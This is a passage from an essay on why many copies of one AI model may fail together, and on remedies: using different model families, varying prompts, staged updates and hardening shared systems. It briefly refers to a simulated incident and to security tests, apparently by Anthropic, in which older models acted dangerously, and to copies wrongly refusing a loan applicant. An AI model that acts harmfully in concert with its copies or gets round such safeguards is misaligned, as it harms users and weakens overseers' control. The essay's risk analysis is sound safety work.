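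| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Fully independent, equally accurate | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

The real pairs behaved much like this. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By the first method, both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they didn't. By the second, the figures were 8.4 per cent for the same family and 8.9 per cent for different families. A buyer who chooses a second model only because another company made it may therefore gain nothing.

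Choosing models by how they behave makes more sense. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended requests to measure how much structure they shared. Two texts that shrink more together than separately share some structure. Groups of five models whose answers had little structure in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. With this structural difference held fixed, choosing models whose answers differed in meaning didn't reduce their shared errors.

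Using several different models is fairly expensive for such a modest benefit. The company has to pay for them, test each one and perhaps accept a weaker one for the sake of variety. It also gives up identical copies, which are easier to study and correct.

### Telling copies to differ

Giving copies of one model different instructions costs much less, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, and varied the prompting strategy and the programming language. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered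 much more than the prompting strategy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and others, who found that code from a single model remained similar even when the prompt or temperature changed.

Varying the instructions can still remove errors that the instructions cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no groups when the model's answers were drawn independently, but groups appeared when every question in a run shared the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A company that gives all its copies the same examples may therefore be unintentionally causing them to make errors together. Varying the examples can remove this source of shared error, but not the model's own misconceptions.

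There is little direct evidence that AI agents told to vary their behaviour do so. In the game that Ballestero and colleagues used, even rewarding the copies for choosing differently did not reliably make them do so. Identical copies that are all told to be different may think of the same way to do it. It is probably safer to assign the differences from outside, either by giving each copy a number and a separate part of the task or by drawing lots. OpenAI did something like this with its proof and disproof groups.

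Even then, the copies' surroundings may bring them back into step. Floyd and Jacobson found that when a network had more routers than the threshold, scattering them didn't last, because the same feedback synchronized them again. Soldiers ordered to break step on a deck that is already swaying can fall back into step in the same way. Copies that start with different plans may still act together if they read the same shared notes, watch the same price or wait for the same slow server. Anyone who relies on telling copies to act differently should measure what they do some hours later, with as many copies as will run in practice, because the amount of randomness that kept 9 routers out of step would not have been enough for 22.

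### Updating a few copies at a time

A company can also update its copies in stages, perhaps starting with 1 per cent and watching for trouble before continuing. This keeps an update from acting as a common signal to every copy at once, and it limits how many copies a bad update can reach before someone notices.

When a company tries an update on some copies first, the trial is more likely to reveal a fault if those copies do more tasks. Suppose the update introduces a fault that appears, on average, once in every 1,000 tasks. If the updated copies do 1,000 tasks during the trial, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 63 per cent. After 3,000 tasks it is about 95 per cent. But a fault that depends on a rare event, such as a market crash or a particular date, may not appear during the trial, and the company will then install the update everywhere with too much confidence.

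The main drawback of a small trial is delay. When a new model is safer than the old one, as two newer Claude models were in Anthropic's simulated incident, each day of the trial leaves most of the company's copies on the more dangerous version. A small trial is a good default for an ordinary improvement, but an urgent repair may justify going faster.

### Strengthening what the copies share

Engineers stopped the regular losses on the New England network without putting its routers out of step. They changed the software so that a router could keep forwarding traffic while it processed updates. They didn't need to establish whether the routers had been synchronised, because the change worked either way.

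Strengthening the systems that AI copies act on is like repairing a bridge's anchorage. A bolt as thick as Drewry wanted at Broughton would have held whether the riflemen marched in step, strolled or stood still. For AI copies, the equivalent might be a server with spare capacity, a limit on how many requests each customer can send, or a backup that makes a deletion reversible. In Anthropic's security tests, it would have been a closed internet connection. Such measures interrupt feedback that an overloaded system keeps going. They also limit the damage from a common signal or a common disposition, without removing either.

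Strength costs money every day, although the copies may act together only once a year. It also has to be in the right place, because backups with the same weakness can fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety. The bridge at Angers had another cable too, but it broke about a second after the first.

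Some harms don't come from a weak part that a company can repair. If every copy wrongly refuses the same applicant a loan, only a different judgement, from another model or a person, will help. For overloads, runaway trades and deleted files, however, a company can often find and fix the weak part without first working out why its copies act alike. Floyd and Jacobson still preferred to prevent synchronisation as well, because it put an unnecessary burden even on routers that could survive the peaks in traffic.
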